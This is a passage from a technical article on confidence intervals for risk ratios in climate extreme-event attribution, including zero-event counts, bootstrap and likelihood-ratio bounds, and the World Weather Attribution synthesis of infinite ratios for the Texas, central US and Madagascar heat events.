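| 2 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| 43 | 13.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 | 31.3 |
| 100 | 32.9 | 42.9 | 37.0 | 73.4 |

The exact bound first exceeds 1 at five events. If human influence had no effect, each event would be equally likely to fall in either ensemble, and the probability that all five would fall in the factual one would be 1/32, or about 3%. For four events, the probability is 1/16, or about 6%, which is slightly too high to rule out chance at the 95% level.

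The likelihood-ratio bound exceeds 1 with only two events, even though chance alone would put both in the factual ensemble one time in four. The cutoff of 2.706 comes from an approximation for large samples, so it is unreliable with two events. An analyst who relied on this bound for such small counts would often report an effect that did not exist.

Whether a study finds an effect can therefore depend on the method. The documentation for *calc_riskRatio_binom*, a function for these calculations in the climextRemes R package, includes an example with 4 events in 100 factual runs and none in 100 counterfactual runs. By the formulas above, the likelihood-ratio and Koopman bounds are about 2.5 and 1.5, but the exact bound is 0.9, which is compatible with no human influence. A similar case would arise for 1,000-year events in the CAM5.1 ensemble. Its 4,090 factual years should contain about four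 such events, and four events against none in 3,823 counterfactual years give an exact bound of 0.84.

If the event occurs in neither ensemble, the only sensible interval for the risk ratio runs from zero to infinity. As *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) explains, two zeros are likely whenever both probabilities are very small, whether their ratio is 100 or 1/100.

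### The Texas summer of 2011

Paciorek and colleagues applied these methods to the 2011 heat and drought in Texas, where that summer was the hottest and driest in more than a century of records. They used 400 CAM5.1 runs for each world. For the counterfactual runs, the modellers set greenhouse gases and other human influences on the atmosphere to their 1855 levels and removed the estimated human-caused warming from the ocean. The event was a statewide average March–August temperature at least 2.62 °C above the 1961–2010 average. The table shows their results for this threshold and for milder ones, with 90% intervals. The lower end of each interval is a one-sided 95% bound.

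| Threshold above average | Factual events | Counterfactual events | Risk ratio | Koopman interval | Likelihood-ratio interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.62 °C (observed) | 2 | 0 | infinite | 0.74 to infinity | 1.04 to infinity |
| 2.0 °C | 43 | 0 | infinite | 16 to infinity | 31 to infinity |
| 1.5 °C | 129 | 3 | 43 | 17 to 108 | 19 to 133 |
| 1.03 °C (1 in 20 years) | 245 | 11 | 22 | 14 to 36 | 14 to 38 |
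| 0.73 °C (1 in 10 years) | 314 | 40 | 7.9 | 6.1 to 10.1 | 6.2 to 10.2 |
| 0.43 °C (1 in 5 years) | 357 | 90 | 4.0 | 3.4 to 4.6 | 3.4 to 4.7 |

(The paper's appendix gives the likelihood-ratio cutoff as 3.84, but the published bounds match 2.706.)

The estimated ratio is infinite at the two highest thresholds, but the strength of the evidence differs greatly. With 43 events in the factual simulations and none in the counterfactual ones, Koopman's method gives a lower bound of 16 for the ratio. With only two events and none, the lower bound is below one, so human influence could have made the event less likely. A study that reports an infinite ratio should therefore also report the counts or a lower bound.

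The ensemble size also limits the risk ratio that counting can establish. With 400 runs per world, even if the event occurred in every factual run and in no counterfactual run, the upper limit on p0 would be 3/400, so counting could not show that the ratio exceeds about 133.

For the observed threshold, Paciorek and colleagues also fitted an extreme value distribution to the hottest values in the ensembles. The fit gave a p1 of 0.0067 and a p0 of zero, and a likelihood-ratio method for fitted distributions gave a lower bound of 12.8 on the risk ratio. This is much higher than the bound of 1.04 from counting events in the same 400 runs per world. The fit gives a higher bound because it also uses runs that came close to the threshold, but it requires an assumption about the shape of the tail.

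A similar result follows from the weaker assumption that warming only shifts the distribution and the shape parameter is zero or negative. The ratio then cannot fall as the threshold rises, so the Koopman bound of 16 for 2.0 °C would also hold for 2.62 °C.

Neither approach worked for the drought. Rainfall was 40% of its historical average, and no run in either world was that dry, so the ratio of counts was undefined. An extreme value fit gave a probability of 0.000088 in the factual world (p1) and zero in the counterfactual world (p0). The estimated ratio was again infinite, but its lower bound was less than 0.01, so the data were compatible with almost any effect, including a large decrease in risk. For milder droughts, the best estimate of the ratio was about 2.

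Paciorek and colleagues recommend reporting results for a range of thresholds, as in the table. They concluded that human influence had made extreme heat, defined as anomalies above 1 °C, at least 10 times as likely. That conclusion accounts only for sampling uncertainty, and they did not assess how well the model represents Texas's climate.

### Why the bootstrap fails at zero

The bootstrap is the most widely used method for estimating uncertainty in this field. The analyst draws *n* runs at random, with replacement, from an ensemble of *n* runs, so some appear several times and others not at all. The analyst does the same for the other ensemble, recalculates the ratio, and repeats this many times. The spread of the recalculated ratios shows how much the estimate might vary from one sample to another. The simplest version, the percentile bootstrap, takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of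 these ratios as the ends of a 90% interval.

If no counterfactual run contains the event, no bootstrap resample of those runs can contain it either. Every recalculated p0 is zero and every defined ratio is infinite, as if there were no uncertainty. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, discuss the equivalent problem in medicine, where a treated group with no events gives a relative risk of zero. They found that researchers had published bootstrap intervals containing only zero.

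Resampling can also produce infinite risk ratios when the counterfactual count is small but positive. With three events in 400 runs, about 5% of the resampled ensembles contain no event. With two events the share is 13%, so the 95th percentile of the ratio is infinite. Some analysts discard the infinite values before calculating the interval, but this has no clear statistical justification.

A plot of the bootstrap's recalculated ratios shows how estimates scatter around a true value, but researchers have often misread it as a probability distribution for the true ratio. If the plot has a long tail towards high ratios, estimates can easily be far too high, so the true ratio may be much lower than the estimate. A reader who misreads the plot will instead conclude that the true ratio may be much higher.

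### How often the intervals contain the true ratio

Paciorek and colleagues compared ten methods on simulated data for which they knew the true ratio. They combined four ensemble sizes from 25 to 400, five ratios from 1 to 16 and five values of p1 from 0.01 to 0.2, and generated 5,000 datasets for each of the 100 combinations. A 95% bound should be on the correct side of the true ratio in 95% of datasets. Lower coverage means the bound is too optimistic, and higher coverage means the interval is wider than necessary.

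The ten methods included five versions of the bootstrap and two other methods based on counts. Wilson's method treats the total number of events as given, as in the derivation above, and applies an approximate interval for a single proportion. Wang and Shan's method guarantees its coverage by testing each proposed ratio under the least favourable value of p1. It must also rank all possible pairs of counts by how strongly they contradict a proposed ratio, and the order is not always obvious. Five events in 10 factual runs and none in 10 counterfactual runs is clearly stronger evidence than five and one, but how it compares with ten and one is less clear. The method settles such cases with a step-by-step search, which is slow for large ensembles.

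The table summarises the results for ensembles of 100 runs.

| Method | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Koopman | mostly conservative | coverage somewhat too low |
| Wang–Shan | mostly conservative | conservative |
| Wilson | mostly conservative | coverage far too low in some settings |
| Standard-error formula | mostly conservative | erratic |
| Likelihood ratio | coverage too low | coverage somewhat too low |
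| Percentile and adjusted percentile (BCa) bootstrap | mostly conservative | erratic |
| Basic and studentised bootstrap | coverage too low | erratic |
| Bootstrap with normal approximation | almost never calculable | almost never calculable |

With 400 runs, coverage was generally closer to 95%. The figures for the bootstrap and the standard-error formula probably overstate how well those methods perform, because Paciorek and colleagues left out datasets for which a method gave no bound. Those two methods often failed when the event was rare and the ratio was high, which are the conditions of most interest here.

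For counts, Paciorek and colleagues recommend Koopman's method or Wang and Shan's, preferring Wang and Shan's when the upper limit matters and the ensemble is small. They also consider the likelihood-ratio method an option, provided readers know its intervals can be too short. They recommend the likelihood-ratio method when p1 and p0 come from fitted extreme value distributions, where the methods based on counts don't apply.

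These recommendations are based on events with a yearly probability of at least 1% and ratios of at most 16. Even within that range, with 100 runs, a p1 of 0.01 and a ratio of 16, about a third of datasets contain no event in either world. With the same number of runs, that share would be higher for a 1,000-year event, which is ten times rarer.

### Unprecedented events in weather records

The same reasoning applies to counts from weather records. In *On the Attribution of a Single Event to Climate Change*, Hansen, Auffhammer and Solow (2014) compared the number of events in periods before and after the climate changed. They expected an unprecedented event to provide strong evidence, but found surprisingly wide intervals.

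For two periods of equal length and no earlier events, their lower bound on the attributable fraction is −18 after one event, 0.18 after five and 0.65 after ten. These correspond to risk ratios of 0.05, 1.2 and 2.9, which match the exact bounds in the table for simulated counts. An earlier record twice as long as the later one raises the bound after ten events to 0.83, or a ratio of 5.7. Excluding a ratio of 1 after a single event would require an earlier record about 19 times as long as the later one.

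Evidence from a single event is even weaker when the analyst chose the event because it was rare in the earlier record. Hansen and colleagues point out that their method is not valid in that case, but most attribution studies begin with an event that attracted attention because nothing like it had happened before.

Larger counts can also leave the risk ratio uncertain. Hansen and colleagues counted 39 intense hurricanes in the North Atlantic in the 30 years from 1950 and 53 in the 33 years from 1980. They estimated an attributable fraction of 0.19, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.44. This interval corresponds to risk ratios between about 0.85 and 1.8, so the data were compatible with either a decrease in risk or a near doubling.

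### Adding one half to each count

A common shortcut is to add 0.5 to each count so that the ratio becomes finite. With the formula in *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies*, the 43 and 0 events in the Texas ensembles become 43.5 and 0.5, and the estimated ratio is 87. This estimate depends heavily on the added constant, which has no basis in the Texas climate. Adding 1 gives a ratio of 44, and adding 0.1 gives 431. For 0 and 0 events, the correction gives a ratio of 1, which looks like evidence of no effect although there are no data on the ratio.

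Medical statisticians have criticised the practice for similar reasons. Möller and Ahrenfeldt object that half an event has no clear probabilistic meaning. Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, discuss software that combines clinical trials and, by default, adds 0.5 to every count in a trial with a zero. They call the correction "frankly incorrect" for this purpose because the combining method does not need it and it biases results towards no effect.

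Corrected counts are easier to justify in an interval than in a point estimate. Some statisticians cited by Cousins and colleagues favour a formula that uses them for the ratio of two Poisson counts, because its coverage is good. For 43 and 0 events, it gives a 90% interval from about 8 to 900. The lower end is a cautious bound, but the central estimate of 87 still results from the choice of constant added to the counts.

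### What a Bayesian analysis adds

In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst begins with a probability distribution for p0, called the prior, and updates it with the data to obtain the posterior. A common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* runs without the event, the posterior density of p0 is

(*n* + 1) × (1 − p0)^*n*

Its 95th percentile is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), which is again almost exactly 3/*n*. Its mean is 1/(*n* + 2), so the estimate of p0 is no longer zero.

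The posterior mean of the risk ratio is infinite. Calculating it requires averaging 1/p0 over the posterior, and because the posterior density is close to *n* + 1 near zero, the integral diverges there. Each simulated draw of p0 still gives a finite ratio, so the average over draws is finite, but it does not settle down as the number of draws increases. Bayesian studies with a zero count should therefore report quantiles of the ratio and not its mean.

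For 43 and 0 events in 400 runs per world, uniform priors give a median ratio of about 63 and a 90% interval from about 14 to 860. The lower limit agrees with the exact bound of 13.9, but the upper limit depends almost entirely on the prior. Möller and Ahrenfeldt consider another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on probabilities near 0 and 1. With that prior, the median is about 190 and the interval runs from about 22 to 22,000. The lower limit changes by a factor of less than two and the upper limit by a factor of about 25, because a count of zero is almost as likely under a small p0 as under a much smaller one.

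Both priors assign zero probability to the event being impossible in the counterfactual world. An analyst could allow for this possibility by assigning some prior probability to p0 being zero. Möller and Ahrenfeldt decided against such priors because the choice of that probability is subjective and strongly influences the result. For example, suppose an analyst gives impossibility a prior probability of one half and spreads the other half uniformly. After 400 runs without the event, the posterior probability of impossibility is 99.75%. But an event that occurs once in 1,000 years in the counterfactual world would also be absent from 400 runs about two-thirds of the time.

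## Confidence intervals when both probabilities come from fitted distributions

Fitting an extreme value distribution makes better use of an ensemble than counting exceedances, but it makes the uncertainty of the risk ratio harder to calculate. Counting involves one unknown probability in each world, while a fit involves a location, a scale and a shape in each, plus a trend if the factual location moves with global temperature. The ratio depends on all six or seven parameters, and small changes in them can alter it enormously when the event is near the upper bound of the counterfactual fit. If the event lies above that bound, the estimated ratio is infinite, so an interval cannot be built around a finite estimate.

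### The central US heatwave of 2011

Jeon and colleagues developed an interval method for this problem and tried it on the hot summer of 2011 in a region that includes Texas and Oklahoma. They had observations for 1901–2012, five factual runs of the same years from the climate model CCSM4, and twelve 100-year counterfactual runs with greenhouse gases, aerosols and ozone at pre-industrial levels.

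According to the extreme value fit to the observations, a summer at least as hot as 2011 had a probability of 0.032, or about once in 31 years. In the model, whose summers vary too much, the same anomaly had a probability of 0.657 in the factual fit and 0.132 in the counterfactual fit. The resulting risk ratio is about 5, but it describes an event that was much more common in the model than in the observations.

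Jeon and colleagues therefore used the model's equally rare temperature instead of the observed one, a step they call quantile bias correction. With p1 set to 0.032, that temperature was 4.842 °C above average. The counterfactual fit gave it a p0 of 0.000000015, so the risk ratio was about 2,100,000. (The way they grouped the simulated summers contributed to this figure, as explained below.)

The correction also helps in the opposite case, where a model varies too little and the observed temperature lies above the upper bound of its factual fit, so even p1 is zero. However, it assumes that the model's tail behaves like the real one, and a century of data is too short to check this. Jeon and colleagues also warn that the correction can hide serious errors in how a model produces heatwaves.

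The ratio is so large because the event is only 0.14 °C below the upper bound of the counterfactual fit. That fit has a location of 1.415 °C, a scale of 0.638 °C and a shape of −0.179, so its upper bound is 1.415 + 0.638/0.179 = 4.98 °C.

### Where the delta method fails

The delta method is the textbook way to get a standard error for a complicated function of several estimates. It replaces the function with a straight-line approximation around the best fit:

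variance of ln(risk ratio) ≈ **g**ᵀ**Vg**

Here **V** is the covariance matrix of the parameter estimates, and **g** contains the derivative of the log ratio with respect to each parameter. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimated log ratio.

The approximation breaks down near the upper bound. For a rare event at a distance *d* below the bound, raising the counterfactual location lowers the log ratio at a rate of

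1/(|ξ| × *d*)

In the 2011 example, this is 1/(0.179 × 0.137), or about 41 per degree. Under the delta method, a 0.1 °C error in the location therefore changes the ratio by a factor of about 60 in either direction. In fact, raising the location by 0.1 °C divides the ratio by about 21, lowering it by 0.1 °C multiplies the ratio by about 1,500, and lowering it by 0.14 °C makes the ratio infinite.

Jeon and colleagues obtained a 95% delta-method interval from about 114,000 to 39 million for the risk ratio. This interval is misleadingly precise because it excludes infinity, although a small change in the fit would make the ratio infinite, and much smaller ratios that are also compatible with the data. The delta method gives no interval when the event is at or above the bound.

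### Where refitting to resampled data fails

The bootstrap avoids the straight-line approximation by refitting the distributions many times. Jeon and colleagues created 500 resamples by drawing whole runs at random with replacement, then drawing years within them. For each resample, they refitted the factual distribution, found the temperature with a probability of 0.032, and calculated that temperature's probability in a refitted counterfactual distribution.

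Refitted distributions vary, unlike resampled zero counts, because each has its own upper bound. In this case, however, 246 of the 500 refits gave an infinite ratio. Jeon and colleagues calculated an interval of about 4,700 to 700 billion from the remaining 254 and warned that it was unreliable.

Keeping the infinite values does not rescue the interval. They had used the basic bootstrap, which reflects the resampled values around the estimate on the logarithmic scale:

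- lower limit = 2 × estimate − 97.5th percentile of the refits
- upper limit = 2 × estimate − 2.5th percentile of the refits

Refits that give very high ratios therefore reduce the lower limit. Almost half the refits give an infinite ratio, so the 97.5th percentile is infinite and the lower limit falls to zero, while the upper limit stays finite. The interval would then include the possibility that human influence had prevented such heatwaves, but exclude an infinite ratio.

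The percentile bootstrap uses the same refits without reflecting them. The published interval implies that the 2.5th percentile of the finite refits was a ratio of about 6, so a percentile interval that kept all 500 refits would run from somewhat above 6 to infinity. The lower limit can therefore range from zero to several thousand, depending on which of the two standard versions of the bootstrap is used and whether infinite values are kept.

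Paciorek and colleagues note that the search for the best-fitting parameters often does not converge for some of the resampled datasets, and that it is unclear how to handle those datasets.

### The likelihood-ratio bound

Jeon and colleagues instead looked for the smallest risk ratio that the data do not reject. This is test inversion, as with counts, but each test now requires fitting both distributions under a constraint. The steps are:

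1. Fit the factual and counterfactual distributions without any constraint, and record the highest joint log-likelihood, which measures how well the two fits together explain the simulations.
2. Choose a candidate risk ratio *r*, which sets p0 equal to p1/*r*.
3. Write *z* for the temperature that has probability p1 in the factual distribution, and solve for the counterfactual location μ₀ that gives *z* a probability of exactly p1/*r*:

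   μ₀ = *z* + (σ₀/ξ₀) × {1 − [−ln(1 − p1/*r*)]^(−ξ₀)}

4. Maximise the joint log-likelihood again over the six parameters that remain free. These are the two location coefficients, the scale and the shape of the factual distribution, and the scale σ₀ and shape ξ₀ of the counterfactual one.
5. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the result is below the cutoff of 3.841, the data do not reject *r*.
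6. Repeat for other values of *r*. The smallest one not rejected is the lower bound.

An infinite estimate causes no difficulty, because the log-likelihood in the first step is finite even when the ratio is not.

The bound can be so far below the estimate because of the fourth step. For the 2011 event, a ratio of 16 requires a p0 of 0.002. If only the counterfactual location changed, it would have to rise by about 1 °C, which would fit the simulated summers badly. But changing only the shape, from −0.179 to −0.05, raises p0 from about one in 70 million to 0.0019 and lowers the ratio to 17. The maximisation finds the combination of such changes that worsens the fit least.

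The table compares the resulting intervals. Jeon and colleagues reported them as base-2 logarithms, which are converted here to ordinary ratios.

| Method | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delta method | 114,000 | 39 million |
| Basic bootstrap, infinite refits discarded | 4,700 | 700 billion |
| Likelihood ratio, uncertainty in p0 only | about 20 | infinity |
| Likelihood ratio, uncertainty in *z* and p0 | 16.1 | infinity |

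Jeon and colleagues concluded that human influence had made the event at least 16.1 times as likely. They describe this as a 95% bound, but as a one-sided bound it has a nominal confidence of 97.5%. The cutoff they used, 3.841, is 1.96 squared, and a normal distribution has 2.5% of its probability above 1.96. The one-sided 95% cutoff of 2.706 would give a bound somewhat above 16.1. The lower ends of the two-sided 95% intervals in the table also have a nominal confidence of 97.5%, so all four can be compared directly.

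It is less certain how close the real coverage comes to 97.5%. The method's lower bounds were too optimistic with counts, and Paciorek and colleagues did not test its coverage for fitted distributions.

### A stable bound and an unstable estimate

Jeon and colleagues repeated the analysis for more and less extreme events by changing p1. The last column of the table shows p1 divided by the lower bound, which is the largest p0 consistent with the data.

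| p1 | Equivalent temperature in the model | Estimated p0 | Estimated risk ratio | Lower bound | Largest p0 not rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.200 | 3.7 °C | 0.0028 | about 70 | 8.0 | 0.025 |
| 0.100 | 4.2 °C | 0.00019 | about 550 | 11.7 | 0.0085 |
| 0.050 | 4.6 °C | 0.0000031 | about 16,000 | 14.8 | 0.0034 |
| 0.032 | 4.8 °C | 0.000000015 | about 2,100,000 | 16.1 | 0.0020 |
| 0.023 | 5.0 °C | 0 | infinite | 16.8 | 0.0014 |
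| 0.010 | 5.3 °C | 0 | infinite | 16.9 | 0.0006 |

Between a 20-year and a 100-year event, the estimated risk ratio rises from 16,000 to infinity, while the lower bound rises only from 14.8 to 16.9. The estimate changes much more because it depends on where the best-fitting tail ends, whereas the bound depends on a longer tail that is still consistent with the simulations. The event is not close to the end of that longer tail, so raising the threshold reduces p0 only a little faster than p1. Jeon and colleagues conclude that researchers can more easily make confident statements about the minimum human influence than about its most likely size.

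An apparent inconsistency in their calculation gives a further test of this. The observed probability of 0.032 is for a single summer, but they fitted the simulations by treating all runs of the same year as one block, so the fitted probabilities are for the hottest of 5 factual summers and the hottest of 12 counterfactual ones. This matches the published counterfactual fit, in which summers exceed the 80th percentile 2.4 times per block, which is 12 × 0.2. Paciorek and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later advised counting every simulated year separately.

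Converting the published parameters to single summers lowers the equivalent temperature from 4.84 to about 3.95 °C. p0 becomes about 0.00008 and the ratio falls to about 400, some 5,000 times smaller than the published one. Yet the lower bound, interpolated from the table, rises by a factor of less than two, to roughly 25.

The bound is not always stable. Jeon and colleagues fixed p1 in advance and considered no events rarer than a 100-year event. Paciorek and colleagues describe a version in which the analyst instead fixes the temperature and estimates p1 from the factual fit. If the event is far in the tail of both fits, p1 is also very uncertain, and the bound can fall sharply, as it did for the Texas drought.

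### How to read the interval

The confidence level of a bound refers to repeated ensembles, in which the bound varies and the model's true risk ratio stays fixed. The refits likewise show how the estimate varies. The 246 infinite refits show that an estimate from an ensemble of this size is often infinite when the true distributions resemble the fitted ones, whose risk ratio is finite. As with counts, a histogram of the refits is not a probability distribution for the true ratio, so the infinite refits do not mean that there was a 49% chance that the heatwave was impossible without human influence. For simple models and large samples, the two distributions are nearly the same and confusing them often does little harm, but they can be very different when the event is near the upper bound of a fitted distribution.

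The repetitions also use the same climate model, so the interval does not account for that model's errors. In the 2011 study, hot summers in the region warmed by 0.40 °C per degree of global warming in the observational fit but by 1.38 °C in the model's factual fit. The observed trend was so weak that a distribution with no trend scored slightly better on a standard criterion for comparing fits.

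This difference between the model and the observations affects the ratio more than sampling error does. Removing about 0.85 °C of global warming from the observational fit reduces the event's probability from 0.032 to about 0.016, a risk ratio of 2, which is far below the lower bound of 16.1. The observed trend is uncertain, and natural variability may have masked some of the warming in this region, so 2 is not necessarily the better estimate. But an interval that included the disagreement would have to extend well below 16.1.

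Jeon and colleagues list three sources of statistical uncertainty: the event's observed probability, its equivalent temperature in the model, and the counterfactual probability of that temperature. Their bound accounts for the last two. They address the first with the table of alternative probabilities, which gives the result for each definition of the event instead of one wider interval that averages over them.

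The interval also assumes that the theoretical distribution exactly describes the hottest 20% of summers. Using that fraction is a compromise, because a seasonal average gives only one value per simulated year.

For events that span several places, analysts also have to assume how strongly extremes at different locations depend on each other. Li and Castro-Camilo (2025), in *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution*, compared three models of this dependence using simulated rainfall over Europe and the United States. The standard model, in which the dependence stays equally strong however extreme the event, tended to inflate the attribution results. In their tests on artificial data, errors in the dependence mattered more than errors in the distributions at single locations. Resampling cannot reveal this kind of error because every refit uses the same dependence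 assumption.

### Infinite values in Bayesian and other recent methods

A Bayesian analysis usually produces several thousand draws from the posterior. Each draw has its own location, scale and shape for the factual and counterfactual distributions, and therefore its own risk ratio. In some draws, the event lies above the upper bound of the counterfactual distribution, so the ratio is infinite.

These draws are valid results. Their share is the posterior probability, given the priors and the form of the distribution, that the counterfactual climate could not have produced the event. Deleting them biases the remaining ratios downwards, so it is sensible to keep them and report quantiles, as with counts, along with the share of infinite draws. If fewer than 95% of the draws are infinite, the 5th percentile is a finite lower bound. A prior that rules out negative shape parameters would prevent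 infinite draws, but only by assuming that temperature has no upper limit.

Paciorek and colleagues think a Bayesian approach is probably the only way to include climate model error in the interval. For example, an ensemble of models with different settings can be treated as draws from a prior over those settings. The result then depends on how well the chosen settings represent scientists' uncertainty.

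*A spatio-temporal statistical framework for heatwave attribution under climate change* fits Bayesian GEV distributions in which neighbouring locations share information, which should make estimates of the shape parameter more stable. It defines a heatwave as at least three consecutive days above the 95th percentile of the counterfactual climate, over at least 60% of a region. At any one location, 5% of counterfactual summer days exceed this threshold by definition, so p0 for a single day cannot be zero. Such a definition makes infinite ratios less likely, but the resulting ratio describes heatwaves in general rather than a record-breaking one.

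*On the role of moderator and mediator variables in conditional event attribution* (2026) replaces the ratio of exceedance probabilities with a ratio of probability densities at the observed value, because the density ratio extends more easily to several variables at once. For the fitted distributions of the 2011 heatwave, the density ratio is a little over 100,000, compared with 2.1 million for the ratio of exceedance probabilities. Both ratios are infinite when the observed value is above the upper bound of the distribution in the denominator, since the probability and the density there are zero.

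Meurer and colleagues apply density ratios to whole summers of daily data and multiply the results for successive years to measure the accumulated evidence for human influence. The method uses ordinary days as well as extreme ones, so the conclusion need not depend on a single event. But if the counterfactual distribution has an upper bound, one observation above it makes the product infinite.

Haufs and colleagues compare several ways of handling infinite values when there is more than one dataset. For most of the methods they test, they keep infinite ratios and infinite upper limits. For climate models in the method used by World Weather Attribution, they follow existing practice and substitute finite numbers. They propose combining the fitted parameters before calculating the ratio, with refitting or resampling to obtain the interval. This produced no infinite values in their simulations,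 but they simulated rainfall using a distribution with a true shape parameter of 0.1, which has no upper bound. With the negative shape parameters typical of heat, the combined distribution would usually have an upper bound, and the ratio would still be infinite for an event above that bound in the counterfactual world.

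## Combining datasets and models when some ratios are infinite

A study by World Weather Attribution usually produces several risk ratios for the same event, one from each observational dataset and one from each climate model. Otto and colleagues describe how the group merges them into a single result, a step called synthesis. The method averages the logarithms of the ratios and gives precise estimates more weight. This average can't be calculated when an estimate or its interval is infinite, so analysts substitute finite numbers, and their choice affects the result.

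### Averaging on the logarithmic scale

Write *m* for the natural logarithm of a best estimate and *s* for its standard error, which is the width of the 95% interval on the logarithmic scale divided by 3.92. The synthesis begins with the *n* observational datasets:

- combined estimate: *m*_obs = average of the *mᵢ*
- combined variance: *s*²_obs = average of the *sᵢ*² + Σ(*mᵢ* − *m*_obs)²/(*n* − 1)

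All the datasets record the same weather, so averaging them cannot reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only one history. The second term adds the uncertainty from disagreement between datasets. Analysts leave this term out when they have only one dataset, because they cannot estimate it.

Climate models each generate their own weather, so their sampling errors are independent and a weighted average makes sense:

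- weight of model *j*: *wⱼ* = 1/(*sⱼ*² + *v*)
- combined estimate: *m*_mod = Σ*wⱼmⱼ* / Σ*wⱼ*

Here *v* is the spread term, an extra variance for disagreement between the models. It starts at zero. If the models differ by more than their sampling errors can explain, analysts raise *v* until

Σ(*mⱼ* − *m*_mod)²/(*sⱼ*² + *v*) = number of models − 1

The last step merges observations and models, with weights *w*_obs and *w*_mod equal to 1 divided by the square of each interval's width. Because the intervals are often lopsided, analysts calculate the distance *d* from the estimate to the limit separately for the upper and lower ends:

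- weighted estimate = (*w*_obs*m*_obs + *w*_mod*m*_mod) / (*w*_obs + *w*_mod)
- weighted distance = √(*w*²_obs*d*²_obs + *w*²_mod*d*²_mod) / (*w*_obs + *w*_mod)
- unweighted estimate = (*m*_obs + *m*_mod)/2
- unweighted distance = ½√(*d*²_obs + *d*²_mod)

(The formula printed in the paper omits the squares on the weights in the second line, but its published results match the version with them.)

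A 2023 drought in the Amazon basin illustrates the method with finite ratios. In *Probabilistic attribution using the rwwa package*, Barnes, Clarke and colleagues estimated from one observational dataset that climate change had made such a drought 225 times as likely, with an interval from 3 to 400,000. After they merged this estimate with six climate models, the ratio was about 33, with an interval from 7 to 200. The models dominated the average because their intervals were much narrower, and the observed estimate of 225 fell outside the merged interval.

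### What infinity does to the weights

If a model's upper limit is infinite, its interval is infinitely wide and its weight is zero. If its best estimate is also infinite, the average contains zero times infinity, which is undefined. In earlier studies, World Weather Attribution replaced infinite upper limits with 10,000, infinite best estimates with 9,999 and infinite lower limits with 9,998.

Otto and colleagues now recommend a different rule for an infinite upper limit. On the logarithmic scale, they set it at

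upper limit = best estimate + 3 × (best estimate − lower limit)

The lower limit is about two standard errors below the best estimate, so the new upper limit is about six above it. Six was chosen because engineers commonly use six standard errors to mark virtually impossible risks.

In *Extreme poverty renders Madagascar highly vulnerable to underreported extreme heat*, Pinto, Barimalala and colleagues list a ratio of 5,000 for the model TaiESM1, with a lower limit of 480 and an infinite upper limit. The table shows how much this model's weight changes from rule to rule, and includes the weight it would receive with an ordinary symmetric interval for comparison. In the last column, the spread term *v* is twice the variance that the symmetric interval implies.

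| Upper limit | Value | Width (log scale) | Weight, no spread term | Weight, large spread term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric interval | 52,000 | 4.7 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Older rule | 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.67 | 0.29 |
| Newer rule | 5.6 million | 9.4 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The older rule gives the model more weight than it would have with an ordinary interval, because 10,000 is only twice the model's best estimate. An infinite upper limit, which indicates great uncertainty, therefore makes the model look precise.

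When the lower limit is also infinite, the older rule gives the model an interval from 9,998 to 10,000. Without a spread term, this narrow interval would give the model hundreds of millions of times the weight of an ordinary one. For example, for the warmest week of October nights in Antananarivo, Madagascar's capital, Pinto and colleagues' table lists the model MPI-ESM1-2-LR with a ratio of 10,000 and both limits at 10,000. A spread term prevents such extreme weights, since no weight can exceed 1/*v*, but the model that provides the least information about the size of the ratio still receives the highest weight.

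The newer rule avoids this by widening the interval. Otto and colleagues write that it halves the model's weight compared with a symmetric interval. It does double the width, but their own formula uses the square of the width. If *s*² is the variance implied by the symmetric interval, the weight changes by a factor of

(*s*² + *v*)/(4*s*² + *v*)

This factor is one quarter when the spread term *v* is zero and one half only when *v* equals 2*s*². When the models disagree strongly, the factor approaches 1, so the rule hardly changes the weight. Analysts who want to halve a model's weight should therefore set the weight directly.

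If the best estimate is also infinite, analysts replace it with the highest finite upper limit among the other models, then calculate the new upper limit as before. If the lower limit is infinite too, they replace it with the highest best estimate among the other models.

These substitutes can be very large. For the average October temperature over Madagascar, the model CanESM5 had an infinite best estimate and a lower limit of 50,000. The highest finite upper limit in the same table is 70 billion, which the rule would use as CanESM5's best estimate. The model's interval would then be so wide that it would have little weight in the combined result. The older rule would have set the best estimate to 9,999, below the model's own lower limit.

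### The Madagascar heat of October 2023

October 2023 was Madagascar's warmest October since at least 1950. Pinto and colleagues estimated that an October this warm has a return period of about 100 years in today's climate. Their only observational source was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines measurements with a weather model. ERA5 gave a ratio of 44,029, with an interval from 681 to 50 million. Of 30 climate models, 20 passed the tests for realism, and their ratios ranged from 330 to infinity.

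Pinto and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to the October averages. This distribution has no upper bound, so a bound cannot explain the infinite ratios in this case. With CanESM5's published warming of 1.8 °C and standard deviation of 0.5 °C, the ratio for a 100-year event is about 6 million. The software probably rounded a tiny p0 to zero. An infinite ratio can therefore result from rounding, in which case calculating with more digits would make it finite.

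Otto and colleagues used this event to compare the two replacement rules. The table gives their weighted results and the upper limits of their unweighted results. The other unweighted figures are recalculated from the published numbers.

| Replacement rule | Weighted ratio | Unweighted ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Older (10,000) | 4,920 (860 to 30,000) | about 13,000 (1,300 to 497,000) |
| Newer | 3,660 (906 to 199,000, as printed) | about 11,000 (1,300 to 431,000) |

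Otto and colleagues write that the newer rule gives a slightly narrower weighted interval. The printed figures are inconsistent with this, since the newer rule's interval runs from 906 to 199,000, a factor of 220, and the older rule's from 860 to 30,000, a factor of 35. From the ERA5 result and the other published figures, one can work out the models' combined interval and then the upper end of each weighted interval. This gives about 30,500 for the older rule, close to the published 30,000, and about 20,000 for the newer rule. The printed 199,000 is therefore probably a misprint for 19,900, which would make the newer rule's interval narrower, as Otto and colleagues say.

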